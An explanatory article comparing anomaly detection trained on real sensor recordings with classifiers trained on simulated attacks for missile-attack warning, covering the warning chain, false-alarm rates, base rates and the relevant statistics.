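# Learning normal activity versus learning simulated attacks in missile-attack detection

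## What missile-warning sensors record and what they have never recorded

Missile-warning systems use infrared satellites and ground radars to detect and report missile launches. Their most serious purpose is to tell national leaders that nuclear missiles are in flight while the leaders can still decide how to respond. Most of the public record concerns the American system, whose sensors have observed thousands of launches in weapons tests, space missions, and conventional wars. No sensor has recorded a nuclear missile attack, because none has happened.

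Warning crews have always worked without recordings of a real attack. This becomes an engineering problem when someone wants to build a machine-learning detector, which is software that learns from examples what to look for instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a detector needs some basis for recognizing an attack, and the archive of real recordings contains no examples of one. How serious this is depends on what the archive does contain and which part of the warning process the detector is meant to help.

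### From a hot spot to the president

Satellites can detect the intense infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive from the US Space Force's Space Operations Command, lists three satellite constellations and seven ground radars for the warning mission. The main satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System and its predecessor, the Defense Support Program. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the newer system images the earth's whole surface every ten seconds. From those images it can determine a missile's type, its speed when the motor burns out, its trajectory and its likely point of impact.

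A detection is one hot spot in one image. Software joins detections that seem to come from the same moving object into a track, and a track that does not come from a real missile or rocket is a false track. False tracks arise because many other things are hot or bright. After a run of false alerts, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system compared the infrared signature of each event with signatures from earlier Soviet launches, and that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground could give similar readings.

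The warning officer on duty then looks at the track, judges whether the sensor report is valid, and passes it up the chain of command. Satellite crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado send their reports to US Space Command's missile warning centers and to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches North American airspace. From there, warnings and threat assessments go to the president, the secretary of defense, the Canadian prime minister and the military commanders. The NORAD commander makes the attack assessment for North America, which is the judgment of whether detected launches are an attack on a given country.

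Ground radars provide an independent check because they track the missile itself rather than the heat of its motor. This check is needed because, according to the Space Force directive, the satellites' warning data "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon, describes two further safeguards. Human analysts weigh the sensor data against the international situation, and a conference call brings independent sources together before anyone presents the president with a threat.

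All of this has to happen during the missile's flight, which lasts about 30 minutes for a land-based intercontinental missile and can be shorter for one launched from a submarine. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timeline of the response to a Russian attack, though it is one expert's reconstruction and not an official document. In it, a satellite detects the launch after about one minute and immediately sends the data to the warning teams. By minute four, the teams at NORAD and at Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. If confidence is medium or high, staff reach the president between minutes four and nine, and a briefing on the threat and the options takes another minute. The ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between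 minutes ten and fifteen. The president has until about minute seventeen to decide, and the first warheads explode from about minute 27.

Experts disagree about the president's share of that time. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes for deliberation, whereas Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best. Chambers and colleagues reject the idea of a fixed countdown to a launch order. They argue that a president can take as long as he or she likes, that assessment and planning alternate, and that a nuclear response is one possible outcome, not the default. Their objection concerns the last steps of the chain, so the warning officer would still have no extra time at the start. On Blair's schedule, about three minutes separate the satellite's detection from the first statement of confidence. For land-based missiles, that statement comes before the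 radars have detected anything. A machine-learning detector meant to inform that statement would have to work within those three minutes and mostly on infrared data.

### Three questions about a launch

People speak loosely of "detecting an attack", but the warning chain answers three separate questions:

- Is this a missile?
- Which missile is it, and where is it going?
- Is this an attack?

Official usage differs a little. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that his institute obtained through a freedom-of-information request, and which newer rules may have replaced. The instruction uses "detection" for picking out a launch or a nuclear explosion from the aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites, and "discrimination" for sorting real events, by features such as location and direction, into those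 that threaten US interests and those that do not. Discrimination in this sense combines the question of where a missile is going with the question of whether somebody is attacking. These questions need to be kept separate for a machine-learning detector, because real examples exist only for the first.

Missile-warning sensors have recorded many real missiles. Some launches are labeled before they happen, because the 2011 instruction sorts domestic and cooperative launches by whether the sensors are likely to see them and whether they could become reportable events. Wars add unscheduled examples. The infrared satellites detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles in January 2020, when Iran fired on US personnel in Iraq, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* credits them with warning of the Iranian strikes of April and October 2024. The US Air Force's intelligence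 center keeps a catalog of the signatures of missiles, aircraft and other military hardware, according to CSIS. Engineers can also check a predicted impact point against the place where the missile came down. Developers can therefore use some real cases to train software to recognize a missile, or to identify its type and destination, and use others to test it.

Attack assessment has no comparable data for nuclear war. Satellites did record the Iranian strikes, and software could learn from those recordings what a conventional salvo against a regional target looks like. An intercontinental nuclear attack would involve different missiles, launch areas and flight paths, and possibly far larger numbers. It is an open question how much can be learned about such an attack from the regional salvos, and no existing recording could settle it.

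An incident in March 1980 shows that sensors can correctly detect missiles when there is no attack. Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Launches from there were not unusual, but for a few minutes the estimate of where one missile was going was too wide. Odom (1980) reported to the president's national security adviser, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that the "fan" of places it might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat and ended it five minutes later, once they had determined that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

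Sensor data alone is also unlikely to show whether a launch is part of an attack. A missile on a test flight and the same missile at the start of an attack may produce the same plume. The two cases differ in the number of launches, their direction, and the political situation, but a satellite does not record the political situation. Agahi (2026) similarly argues in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

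### How much real data there is

Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). The Space Force published these figures in November 2023, in an article about software then in development to weed out false tracks.

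The article does not define "real event". If the ratio applies to the monthly total, it implies between five and six real events a month, or about 65 a year, but other sources point to many more missiles. Hayes cites a video in which the typical count for an uneventful shift at Buckley is between six and 20 missiles; just one such shift a day would mean at least 180 a month. In July 2025 the general in charge of Space Operations Command said, according to Buckley Space Force Base, that the warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. Even two thousand launches over two years would be more than 80 a month. Perhaps "real event" covers only some kinds of launch, or perhaps the ratio describes one stage of the processing. The ratio is good evidence that false tracks vastly outnumber real ones at some point in the system, but it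 is not a reliable guide to how many real launches the archive contains.

CSIS, citing a report in *Aviation Week*, says that the Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014 and over 7,000 between January and August 2015. CSIS gives these figures as a sign of the satellites' growing work on things other than missiles, and the sensors can pick up explosions, fires and plane crashes. Because these figures cover infrared events of many kinds, while the more recent figure of 6,500 a month covers only possible missiles, most of which turn out to be something else, the difference between them does not show that activity has grown tenfold.

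The best public statistics on attack assessment are more than 40 years old, and Hayes notes that no comparable current figures are public. Hart and Goldwater counted the conference calls in which command posts evaluated warning data. There were 1,544 routine calls and 78 about possible threats to North America in 1979, then 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats in the first half of 1980. Four cases in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest level is the missile attack conference, which includes the president, and nobody had ever convened one by October 1980.

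### What the software does now

Present warning software consists mostly of fixed rules. According to SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, early-warning systems use rule-based programs to identify a ballistic missile's launch and trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Because developers set the rules, the program's behavior is predictable, and anyone with access can trace why it reached a result. However, the rules cover only the situations their developers anticipated, so they need continuous and extensive revision to handle new ones.

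The Space Force is replacing much of the system around these rules. In September 2025 a warning squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software under a program called FORGE, which is meant to serve both the existing satellites and their successors. Space Operations Command promised that the software would be faster, more accurate, more automated and better protected against cyberattack, but did not mention machine learning.

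The Pentagon is now trying to buy software that uses machine learning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, asked companies to submit proposals by September 24, 2026 for software that fuses satellite, radar and other data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats, with a confidence score on each alert. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) quotes the unit's complaint that existing tools make it hard to tell closely spaced objects apart, track emerging threats and keep threat models current. The unit wants bidders to show improvements in detecting, characterizing and attributing events. Those criteria mostly concern what an object is and where it came from, for which real recordings exist.

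### How to score a detector

A missile-attack detector scores each event in the sensor data and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Each event has one of four outcomes: a detected attack, a missed attack, a false alarm, or a harmless event that raises no alert.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Detected attack | Missed attack |
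| **No attack** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is how often it flags something harmless, expressed either as the share of harmless events that set off an alert or as the number of false alarms per year. At 6,500 events a month, a per-event rate of one in a thousand sounds small but amounts to 78 false alarms a year.

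Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem". According to the 2011 instruction in Hayes's analysis, the balance can be adjusted, but erroneous reports can never be eliminated. The instruction sets the balance differently for different users. Commanders in a war zone accept more false reports in exchange for speed because they may have only minutes to get troops under cover, while warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has to be unambiguous.

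The base rate is the share of examined events that are what the detector is meant to find, and how much to trust an alert depends on it. Taken at face value, the Space Force's ratio means that about 65 of 78,000 potential missile events in a year are real. A detector that flagged 99 percent of the real events and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would raise about 64 correct alerts and 779 false ones, so only about one alert in thirteen would be real.

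That calculation is about real events, for which engineers can measure both rates. For nuclear attack, the upper row of the table is empty because there is no real attack on which to measure a detection rate. Engineers can still count false alarms on real data, but the base rate is a guess about world politics. Both approaches to building a detector, learning normal activity and learning simulated attacks, have to work without data from a real attack.

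Anomaly detection means learning what normal data look like and flagging data that differ. Engineers train the model on recordings of ordinary launches and background, and the training requires no examples of an attack.

In supervised classification, a detector learns to tell labelled classes apart, here attack and non-attack. For the attack class, engineers use simulated attacks, which are computer-generated sensor data based on what they expect an attack to look like.

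## The case for learning normal activity from real data

Anomaly detection uses the archive's real instrument recordings of thousands of launches and far more fires, reflections and other background events. Simulating an attack requires guessing which missiles an enemy would fire, from where, and in what order, but training a detector only on ordinary activity does not. An attack that nobody foresaw can still stand out, provided it differs from ordinary activity in something the detector measures.

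Particle physicists make the same argument because they too look for things they have never recorded. Nachman (2020), in *Anomaly Detection for Physics Analysis and Less than Supervised Learning*, describes the usual search, in which physicists pick a theory, simulate the particle it predicts, and tune their test to that simulation. Learning directly from collision data could extend the search to particles that no theory has predicted. He also warns that when physicists simulate the ordinary events, any serious error in the simulation shows up as an anomaly, a problem that real recordings of ordinary activity avoid.

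The search for radio signals from other civilizations shows how a guess about the sender can narrow a search. Nobody knows how strong such a signal would be, whether it would be continuous, or how it would carry information. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Gajjar, Siemion and colleagues, 2019) explains that astronomers have often looked for signals confined to a very narrow band of frequencies. Early human transmitters produced many such signals, and they are easy to tell from natural sources. Searches for more complex signals have been very limited. Starting with narrow-band signals is sensible, but it favors civilizations that broadcast as humans did. A detector trained on simulated attacks could be similarly biased toward an enemy who fights as the simulation's designers expected.

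The missile archive certainly contains no nuclear attack, an advantage that many other fields lack. In computer security, for example, the "normal" traffic used to build a detector may include break-ins that nobody noticed. A model of normal activity is also simpler to update in principle, because engineers can refit it on last month's recordings without waiting for intelligence about an enemy's new missile. Peck reported the Pentagon's complaint that existing tools struggle to keep threat models current.

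Writers on nuclear policy already expect machine learning to help detect unusual activity. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, list both launches and "unusual activity in an adversary's military posture" among the things early warning might detect. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, expects AI to make anomaly detection in early warning more accurate. Neither publication describes a working detector, so most of the evidence on how the method behaves comes from statistics and physics.

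### From recordings to an alert

An engineer first chooses the features, which are the numbers that describe each case. For a track, they might be the launch point, heading, burn time, peak brightness and speed when the motor burns out. The engineer must then prepare the raw numbers. Cheng, Gonski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards anomaly detection searches for new physics signatures including Higgs bosons*, used 19 features for each simulated particle collision. They took logarithms of quantities that are always positive, rescaled the continuous features to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and left any features a collision lacked out of its score. The engineer of a warning system would have to make similar decisions, such as how to handle a track that clouds hid for its first twenty seconds.

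Next, the engineer fits a model of normal data. The simplest one consists of the average of each feature and the covariance, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score of a new case is its distance from the average, scaled by the covariance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new case, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The scaling matters because a combination of values can be unusual even when each value alone is not. Suppose burn time and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, so long burns are nearly always bright. A track two standard deviations above average on both has a distance D of about 2.1. A track two standard deviations above average in burn time but two below in brightness has a distance of about 8.9, because long, dim burns are very rare in the data.

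The last step is to set the threshold, which depends on how many false alarms the crew can tolerate. With 6,500 potential missile events a month, one false alarm a month means flagging one harmless event in 6,500. If burn time and brightness followed a Gaussian distribution exactly, the right threshold would be a distance of 4.2. Real data rarely fit that well, so it is safer to set aside some recordings, score them with the finished model, and choose the score that one in 6,500 of them exceeds. Even a full year of events would include only about a dozen above that score, so the estimate would be rough. The procedure also sets only the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate.

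A single average with its covariance describes one oval cluster of data, but ordinary activity forms several clusters, because space launches, missile tests, forest fires and sunlight on high clouds have little in common. One-class methods draw a boundary around most of the training data, whatever its shape, and flag anything outside. The engineer decides roughly what share of the training cases may fall outside. A looser boundary gives fewer false alarms but makes an attack more likely to pass as normal.

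An autoencoder is a more elaborate alternative that uses one neural network to compress each case into fewer numbers and another to rebuild the original from them. Training on ordinary cases adjusts both networks until the rebuilt versions come close to the originals. The compressed form is too small to hold every detail, so it preserves mainly the regularities of the training data. A case without those regularities comes out distorted, and the size of the distortion is its anomaly score. In an example that Nachman reproduces, an autoencoder made much smaller errors when rebuilding common sprays of particles than when rebuilding sprays from top quarks, which were absent or rare in its training data.

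An autoencoder can reconstruct a very improbable case almost perfectly. Nachman shows this with two correlated features, and the missile example works the same way. An autoencoder that compresses burn time and brightness into a single number may preserve only a track's position along the line on which both features rise together. A track six standard deviations above average on both features lies on that line. Under the Gaussian model, a track at least that far from the average should occur about six times in a billion, yet the autoencoder reconstructs it without error and raises no alert. A missile much larger than any in the archive could produce such a track. The covariance-scaled distance would flag it, so detecting a new weapon can depend on which of these two standard methods is used.

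All these methods describe normal activity as particular sensors recorded it. The Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites and is preparing to field a new warning architecture (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The same rocket may look different in a new sensor's data, which would be a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A detector fitted to the old recordings might then flag ordinary launches because a new satellite recorded them. A new satellite also starts with no archive of its own, so there is less usable real data than the total number of recorded launches suggests.

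### Odd tracks and odd patterns

So far, each case has been a single track, but a nuclear attack might not contain any odd tracks. The missiles could be familiar types from familiar bases, with only their number, timing and common direction being unusual. In Nachman's example, a flying elephant is odd by itself, but a crowd of elephants at a watering hole is odd only if it is larger than usual. Noticing that requires a good estimate of the usual number.

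To find odd patterns, an engineer scores stretches of time instead of tracks. The features might be the number of launches in the past ten minutes, the distance between launch sites, and the number of missiles heading the same way.

A calculation shows how strong the evidence from a pattern can appear. Suppose there are 65 real launches a year, as the Space Force's ratio implies at face value, and that launches are independent and equally likely at any time of year. A year has 52,560 ten-minute windows, so the average number of launches per window is 65 ÷ 52,560, or about 0.00124. For events this rare, the probability of three or more in a given window is close to the cube of that average divided by six, which is about 3 in 10 billion. Across all the windows in a year, this would happen about once in 60,000 years. Sliding the window continuously, to catch groups that straddle a boundary,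 reduces the interval to about 20,000 years.

On these numbers, three launches in ten minutes would almost never happen by chance. However, this result is very sensitive to the launch rate, because the probability scales with the cube of that rate. At 180 missiles a month, the low estimate from the crew video that Hayes cites, three or more launches would fall in the same ten-minute window by chance about once every 20 months.

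The assumption that launches are independent is even weaker. Armed forces often fire missiles in groups on a common order, and the four missiles that Soviet forces launched in March 1980 were part of one training exercise. According to the calculation, three launches within ten minutes should occur once in 60,000 years, but a country can produce that pattern in a single exercise. If one such exercise takes place every decade, the pattern occurs 6,000 times as often as the model predicts, and every occurrence is harmless.

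Engineers can fix the model by treating each salvo as one event or by feeding in notices of planned exercises. They then need to know how often salvos of different sizes occur, and an archive with many launches may hold few salvos. They also have to decide whether the Iranian strikes of 2020 and 2024 count as normal. Including them may lead the detector to treat a dozen missiles at once as normal, while leaving them out may mean that every regional war sets it off. The usual rates could also change in a crisis, when the estimate matters most.

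A correct probability would tell the warning officer how likely ordinary activity is to produce the pattern. To estimate the probability that the pattern is an attack, the officer would also need to know how likely an attack is to produce it and the base rate of attacks.

### What the method assumes about attacks

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) showed in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that anomaly detection always relies on some assumption about attacks, even if nobody states it. Part of the method's appeal is the idea that it needs no such assumption.

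They start from a common definition of anomalies as cases that fall where normal data are sparse. "Sparse" only has a meaning relative to another distribution over the possible cases, called the reference distribution. The detector flags a case x when h(x), the density of normal data at x relative to this reference, is at or below a threshold ρ.

Now consider an ordinary classification task. An engineer labels the real recordings "normal", draws artificial cases from the reference distribution, labels those "anomalous", and mixes the two groups in the ratio 1 to ρ. At any point x, the probability that a case is normal is

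h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

This is greater than one half exactly when h(x) is greater than ρ. The best possible classifier for the artificial task therefore has the same decision boundary as the best possible anomaly detector. In effect, the detector is a classifier whose examples of attacks come from the reference distribution.

According to Steinwart and colleagues, many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbor density estimation, implicitly use a uniform reference. A uniform reference gives equal weight to every combination of feature values in the range considered. In missile warning, that could mean treating an attack from the middle of the Sahara toward the South Pole as no less plausible than one from a known missile base toward North America. An engineer can choose a more realistic reference, perhaps one limited to trajectories that real missiles can fly from places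 where an enemy could put them. Each such refinement adds knowledge about attacks and brings the design closer to training on simulated ones.

The result also helps defenders of anomaly detection. Because nobody knows exactly where normal data are thin, engineers had no reliable way to compare two detectors using normal test recordings alone. Once they specify a reference, they can measure how well each detector separates held-out real recordings from artificial cases drawn from that reference. This test can rank the detectors relative to the reference, but it doesn't measure how many real attacks either would catch.

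Another problem with a uniform reference is that what counts as uniform depends on the choice of variables. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) base their objection on this dependence in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, arguing that the problem would remain even if a model had learned the density of normal data perfectly.

Suppose the brightness b of background events has density e^(−b), so faint events are common and bright ones are rare. An engineer could use either brightness or its logarithm as the feature. Both carry the same information, since each can be computed from the other, but their densities differ because taking logarithms stretches some ranges and squeezes others.

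| Event | Brightness b | Density on the brightness scale | Density on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Bright | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The bright event is the least normal of the three on the first scale, while the faint event is the least normal on the second. If the engineer replaced each brightness with its percentile rank, every event would have the same density and none would be anomalous. Taking logarithms therefore changes which event sets off the alert, although it looked like routine preparation in the physics example.

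In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that image models trained on photographs of everyday things such as dogs and trucks gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. Geometry makes this less strange. With a hundred independent Gaussian features, the density is highest where every feature is exactly average, but practically no real case is average in all hundred. If a case did match every average, it would receive the most normal score possible, even though nothing like it had ever occurred.

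Those image models are now old, but Cheng and colleagues described a different weakness in 2026. An earlier version of their search used an autoencoder to compress particle-collision data before other software looked for anomalies. The training data contained very few electrons, muons or jets from bottom quarks, so the compressed data carried little information about them, and the search was insensitive to some new processes that produce them. The team added features and retrained the autoencoder on a wider range of ordinary processes, including some that produce many of these particles. Choosing those additions required some idea of what a new process might produce. The evidence comes from simulated collisions, but a missile-warning autoencoder could fail in the same way on anything that barely varies in peacetime, such as the number of missiles in flight at once.

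A dozen physically meaningful features may be enough to describe a track, while a photograph has thousands of pixels. Defenders of anomaly detection can point out that having fewer features reduces the geometric problem. But this does not answer Le Lan and Dinh, who say their objection goes beyond the difficulties of high-dimensional data, and the brightness example has only one feature.

A better reply is to score cases by a ratio of two densities. A change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the order of the cases stays the same. The relative density h(x) is such a ratio, provided the engineer fixes one reference distribution and converts it along with the data. Nachman discusses another ratio, between the density of ordinary background and the density of the data under examination. In theory, this is the best possible test of whether the two differ.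 It suits groups of unusual events better than single ones, because estimating the second density requires a reasonable number of new cases.

Fixing the reference removes the reordering problem, but choosing the reference is still a judgment about attacks, and Le Lan and Dinh ask for such assumptions to be explicit. A broad reference assumes much less than a simulated battle plan does, so it is defensible to claim that anomaly detection needs weaker assumptions about attacks than simulation does. Experiments in other sciences have measured how much these weaker assumptions raise or lower sensitivity.

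### Monitoring the sensors themselves

Most of these objections are weaker when engineers apply the same methods to the warning system's own equipment. Sensor-health monitoring looks for unusual readings that suggest a faulty instrument rather than an event in the world. Agahi proposes it for nuclear warning and credits the idea to UNIDIR. She notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so software that recognized a faulty sensor could help operators see why a warning had appeared.

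Detecting instrument faults avoids the central difficulty of attack detection, which is the lack of real examples. Instruments fail, so engineers can collect real faults and also create them deliberately in test equipment. They can therefore measure a detection rate for known faults as well as a false-alarm rate. A fault alert does not imply anything about an enemy's intentions, and the natural first response is to check the instrument or compare it with another one.

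Missile-warning satellites need such checks. The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* describes an unreleased Space Force report on a new warning constellation, which had 42 satellites in orbit and a goal of launching 154. The report warned of a high probability that mission-critical defects would be discovered only in orbit. But new satellites have only a short record of normal behavior, so a health monitor would have the least data when design faults are likely to emerge. Comparing satellites of the same design could help, unless they all share the defect.

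The Aerospace Corporation and Google have built a proof of concept of anomaly-detection software for satellite fleets in general. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace, Google apply AI to satellite anomaly detection for LEO constellations*, the software combines data from spacecraft, their payloads and ground networks, and looks for patterns outside expected operating conditions instead of relying on fixed limits. It can also connect an odd reading with recent events, such as a change in the payload's activity. Operators still evaluate the software's recommendations and choose the response, according to the same publication's *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*. Neither report gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

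Published test scores for this kind of software can also be misleading. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) identifies three NASA datasets in which one unbroken stretch labelled anomalous made up more than half of the test data. In about a dozen more datasets, such a stretch covered at least a third. Real faults are much rarer, so operators can learn little from a good score on these data about how many false alarms they would face for each real fault.

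The civilian nuclear industry has considered a similar application. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes workshops in which regulators, plant licensees and technologists examined an AI system for finding anomalies in live operating data. They valued early detection of deviations, but noted that the system's output was difficult to explain and that independent layers of protection needed to stay in place.

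Independent layers matter even more in missile warning, because a health alert could lead people to dismiss a true report. An attack might begin with interference against the sensors, and a very large salvo could produce readings unlike any a healthy sensor had produced before. If software automatically discarded data from a sensor that appeared faulty, it could remove the first evidence of an attack. It would be safer to show the warning officer the health alert next to the missile report.

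## The case for learning attacks from simulation

The warning officer needs to know whether there is an attack, and unusual activity is only an indirect sign of one. An anomaly detector could flag a new commercial rocket from a new spaceport because it looks unlike anything in the archive, and the officer would lose part of the three minutes available finding out that it was harmless. A salvo of familiar missiles heading for North America, on the other hand, deserves an alert even if every track in it looks ordinary.

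A supervised classifier is trained to recognize attacks, but it has to learn from simulated ones. Its defenders can argue that known physics governs most of what a sensor would record during an attack. They can also argue that, at the same false-alarm rate, a detector built for one kind of signal will pick up fainter examples of it than a detector that reacts to anything unusual.

### What physics settles and what it leaves open

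A country can hide the design of a missile, but the missile still has to obey gravity. To reach its target it needs a certain minimum speed v when its last motor burns out:

v² = 2gR · sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity at the earth's surface, R is the earth's radius, and φ is the angle between the launch point and the target as seen from the earth's center. The formula leaves out air resistance, the earth's rotation and the missile's height at burnout. For a target 10,000 km away, φ is about 90 degrees and the minimum speed is about 7.2 km per second. Every ballistic missile with that range has to reach roughly that speed, whoever built it, so an engineer can simulate a plausible trajectory without knowing the missile's design.

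Physics also describes how a rocket's exhaust looks to a satellite. At wavelengths near 4.3 micrometers, carbon dioxide in the air absorbs most of the radiation from the ground, while the hot gas in the plume radiates strongly, so the satellite sees a bright plume against a dark background. The plume's exact brightness is harder to predict. In *Launch Operations for Direct Ascent Trajectory and Re-entry vehicles*, a master's thesis in space engineering, López García (2026) explains that a plume is bright at low altitude because the exhaust keeps burning in the surrounding air. The plume dims higher up, where the exhaust mixes less effectively with oxygen, and its brightness changes again with each change of stage or thrust. His simulation models flight paths but not plume brightness.

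ASSET, a US military simulator, generates infrared sensor data with realistic noise and instrument flaws, according to the Air Force Institute of Technology's *AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool*. Every simulated object has a known position and brightness, which real recordings rarely provide.

ASSET also provides the best public evidence that simulated infrared data can stand in for real data. Developers used it to build processing software for a wide-field satellite sensor before the sensor launched in 2022. When real data arrived, the software needed "only minimal adjustments" and was ready more than six months sooner, according to Space Systems Command's *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation*. The command is ASSET's main sponsor and made the claim while announcing an award the ASSET team won in December 2025. It gave no error rates and did not say whether the software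 used machine learning. The real data would have tested how well ASSET simulates the sensor and its background, but not how well anyone can simulate an enemy's attack.

Even so, the example shows that engineers can work around a new satellite's lack of archived data by simulating its data before launch.

Simulation can also fill gaps in the data from real launches. In *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, Dichter trained a classifier on 122 real space launches, using altitudes and speeds from the public webcasts of three rocket manufacturers. It misidentified the rocket family in about 12 percent of trials and the intended type of orbit about as often. Errors were more likely for launches on less common paths, because the classifier had no similar examples. Dichter planned to add simulated flights and estimated that covering the performance range of a single rocket takes thousands of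 examples, but no intercontinental missile has had that many test flights.

This physics does not determine how an enemy would use its missiles, so engineers have to assume a war plan to simulate an attack rather than just a missile.

### From a simulation to an alert

López García's thesis shows how to build a launch classifier from simulated flights. He generated about 7,000 ballistic missile trajectories with ranges of 1,000 to 13,000 km, 8,500 trajectories of weapons that climb straight from the ground to hit a satellite, and 7,000 space launches. For the shorter-range missiles, he varied one property at a time, such as exhaust speed or propellant mass, and then rotated each basic trajectory through every compass direction. His intercontinental missiles are all versions of the American Minuteman III, with the structure's mass held fixed.

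He then simulated what satellites would measure. Each of six satellites in geostationary orbit records only the direction of the missile, so at least two must detect it before software can estimate its position. López García added a random error to every angle. The smallest error he tried was 15 microradians, which at a distance of 36,000 km shifts the missile's apparent position by about 500 meters. The software calculates speed and acceleration from successive positions, which magnifies the errors.

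The classifier compares the new missile's speed, climb angle and acceleration with those of the training trajectories at the same altitude, then turns the labels of the 25 most similar cases into a probability for each class. The classifier combines these probabilities as the missile climbs, so earlier evidence still counts when part of the flight is ambiguous. It identified every test trajectory correctly at several altitudes when the measurements were perfect. Noise made it less accurate at low altitudes, where it had few measurements, but its accuracy improved as the missile climbed. Most of the remaining mistakes were between ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which fly similar paths for part of the ascent.

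These results provide little evidence about how the classifier would treat an unfamiliar missile. López García drew the test trajectories at random from the same database as the training trajectories, so many test missiles probably had a close match in the training set that differed only slightly in direction. Every test case was also a launch, and the classifier identifies the type of rocket rather than whether somebody is attacking. The test included no forest fires or reflections, so the thesis gives no false-alarm rate for them.

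A warning detector must find missiles among everything else a satellite records. *Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (Sinn, 2019) describes an early attempt, which used ASSET to simulate satellite scenes containing moving points and trained neural networks to detect those points. One network, which labelled each pixel as object or background, reached 90 and 88 percent pixel accuracy in two of the experiments. Pixel accuracy cannot be converted into false alarms per event, and the scenes, like the objects, were simulated.

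Inserting the simulated missiles into real background recordings is safer, because the recordings include clouds, glare and instrument faults that the simulator's designers might have left out. For each frame, the engineer computes how much of the plume's radiation would reach the satellite, blurs it as the sensor's optics would, and adds it to the recorded pixels.

Inserting simulated missiles into real backgrounds also makes a classifier less likely to learn to recognize the simulator instead of the attack. This can happen when every attack example is simulated and every non-attack example is real. If the simulated plumes flicker less than real ones, for example, the classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by flicker alone. It would then score very well in testing and miss a real attack. Insertion removes some of these clues but not those in the plume itself. Engineers can therefore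 put simulated ordinary launches in the non-attack class as well, so that being simulated no longer predicts the label. They can also train a separate classifier to tell real launches from simulations of the same launches. If it succeeds, the simulations still differ detectably from real launches.

The training set will contain far more attacks than the real world does, perhaps half of all cases, because a classifier learns little from a class it almost never sees. This inflates the probabilities that it reports. If a is the share of attacks in training, a well-trained classifier gives a case x a probability p of being an attack such that

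p / (1 − p) = Λ(x) · a / (1 − a)

Here Λ(x) is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often data like x occur in simulated attacks than in normal activity. To correct the probability, the engineer replaces a with the base rate of attacks in real use. Suppose half the training cases were attacks and the classifier reports a probability of 99 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 99. If one event in a million in real use is part of an attack, the corrected probability is about one in 10,000.

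The corrected probability depends on a guess about the base rate, but the threshold does not. Correcting for the base rate multiplies every event's odds by the same number, so their ranking stays the same. Engineers can therefore set the threshold by measuring the false-alarm rate on held-out real recordings, as they would for an anomaly detector. A mistake in the simulated attacks will make the detector miss more attacks, but the measured false-alarm rate will still be right as long as the background resembles the recordings.

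### How much it helps to know the signal

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the likelihood ratio gives the best possible test when both distributions are known. Written out, it is

Λ(x) = p(x | attack) / p(x | normal)

Among all detectors with a given false-alarm rate, the one that flags the cases with the highest Λ has the highest detection rate. Each region of the data that a detector flags adds some false alarms and catches some attacks, and Λ is the number of attacks caught per false alarm. The best detector therefore flags the regions with the highest Λ first and stops when it reaches the permitted false-alarm rate.

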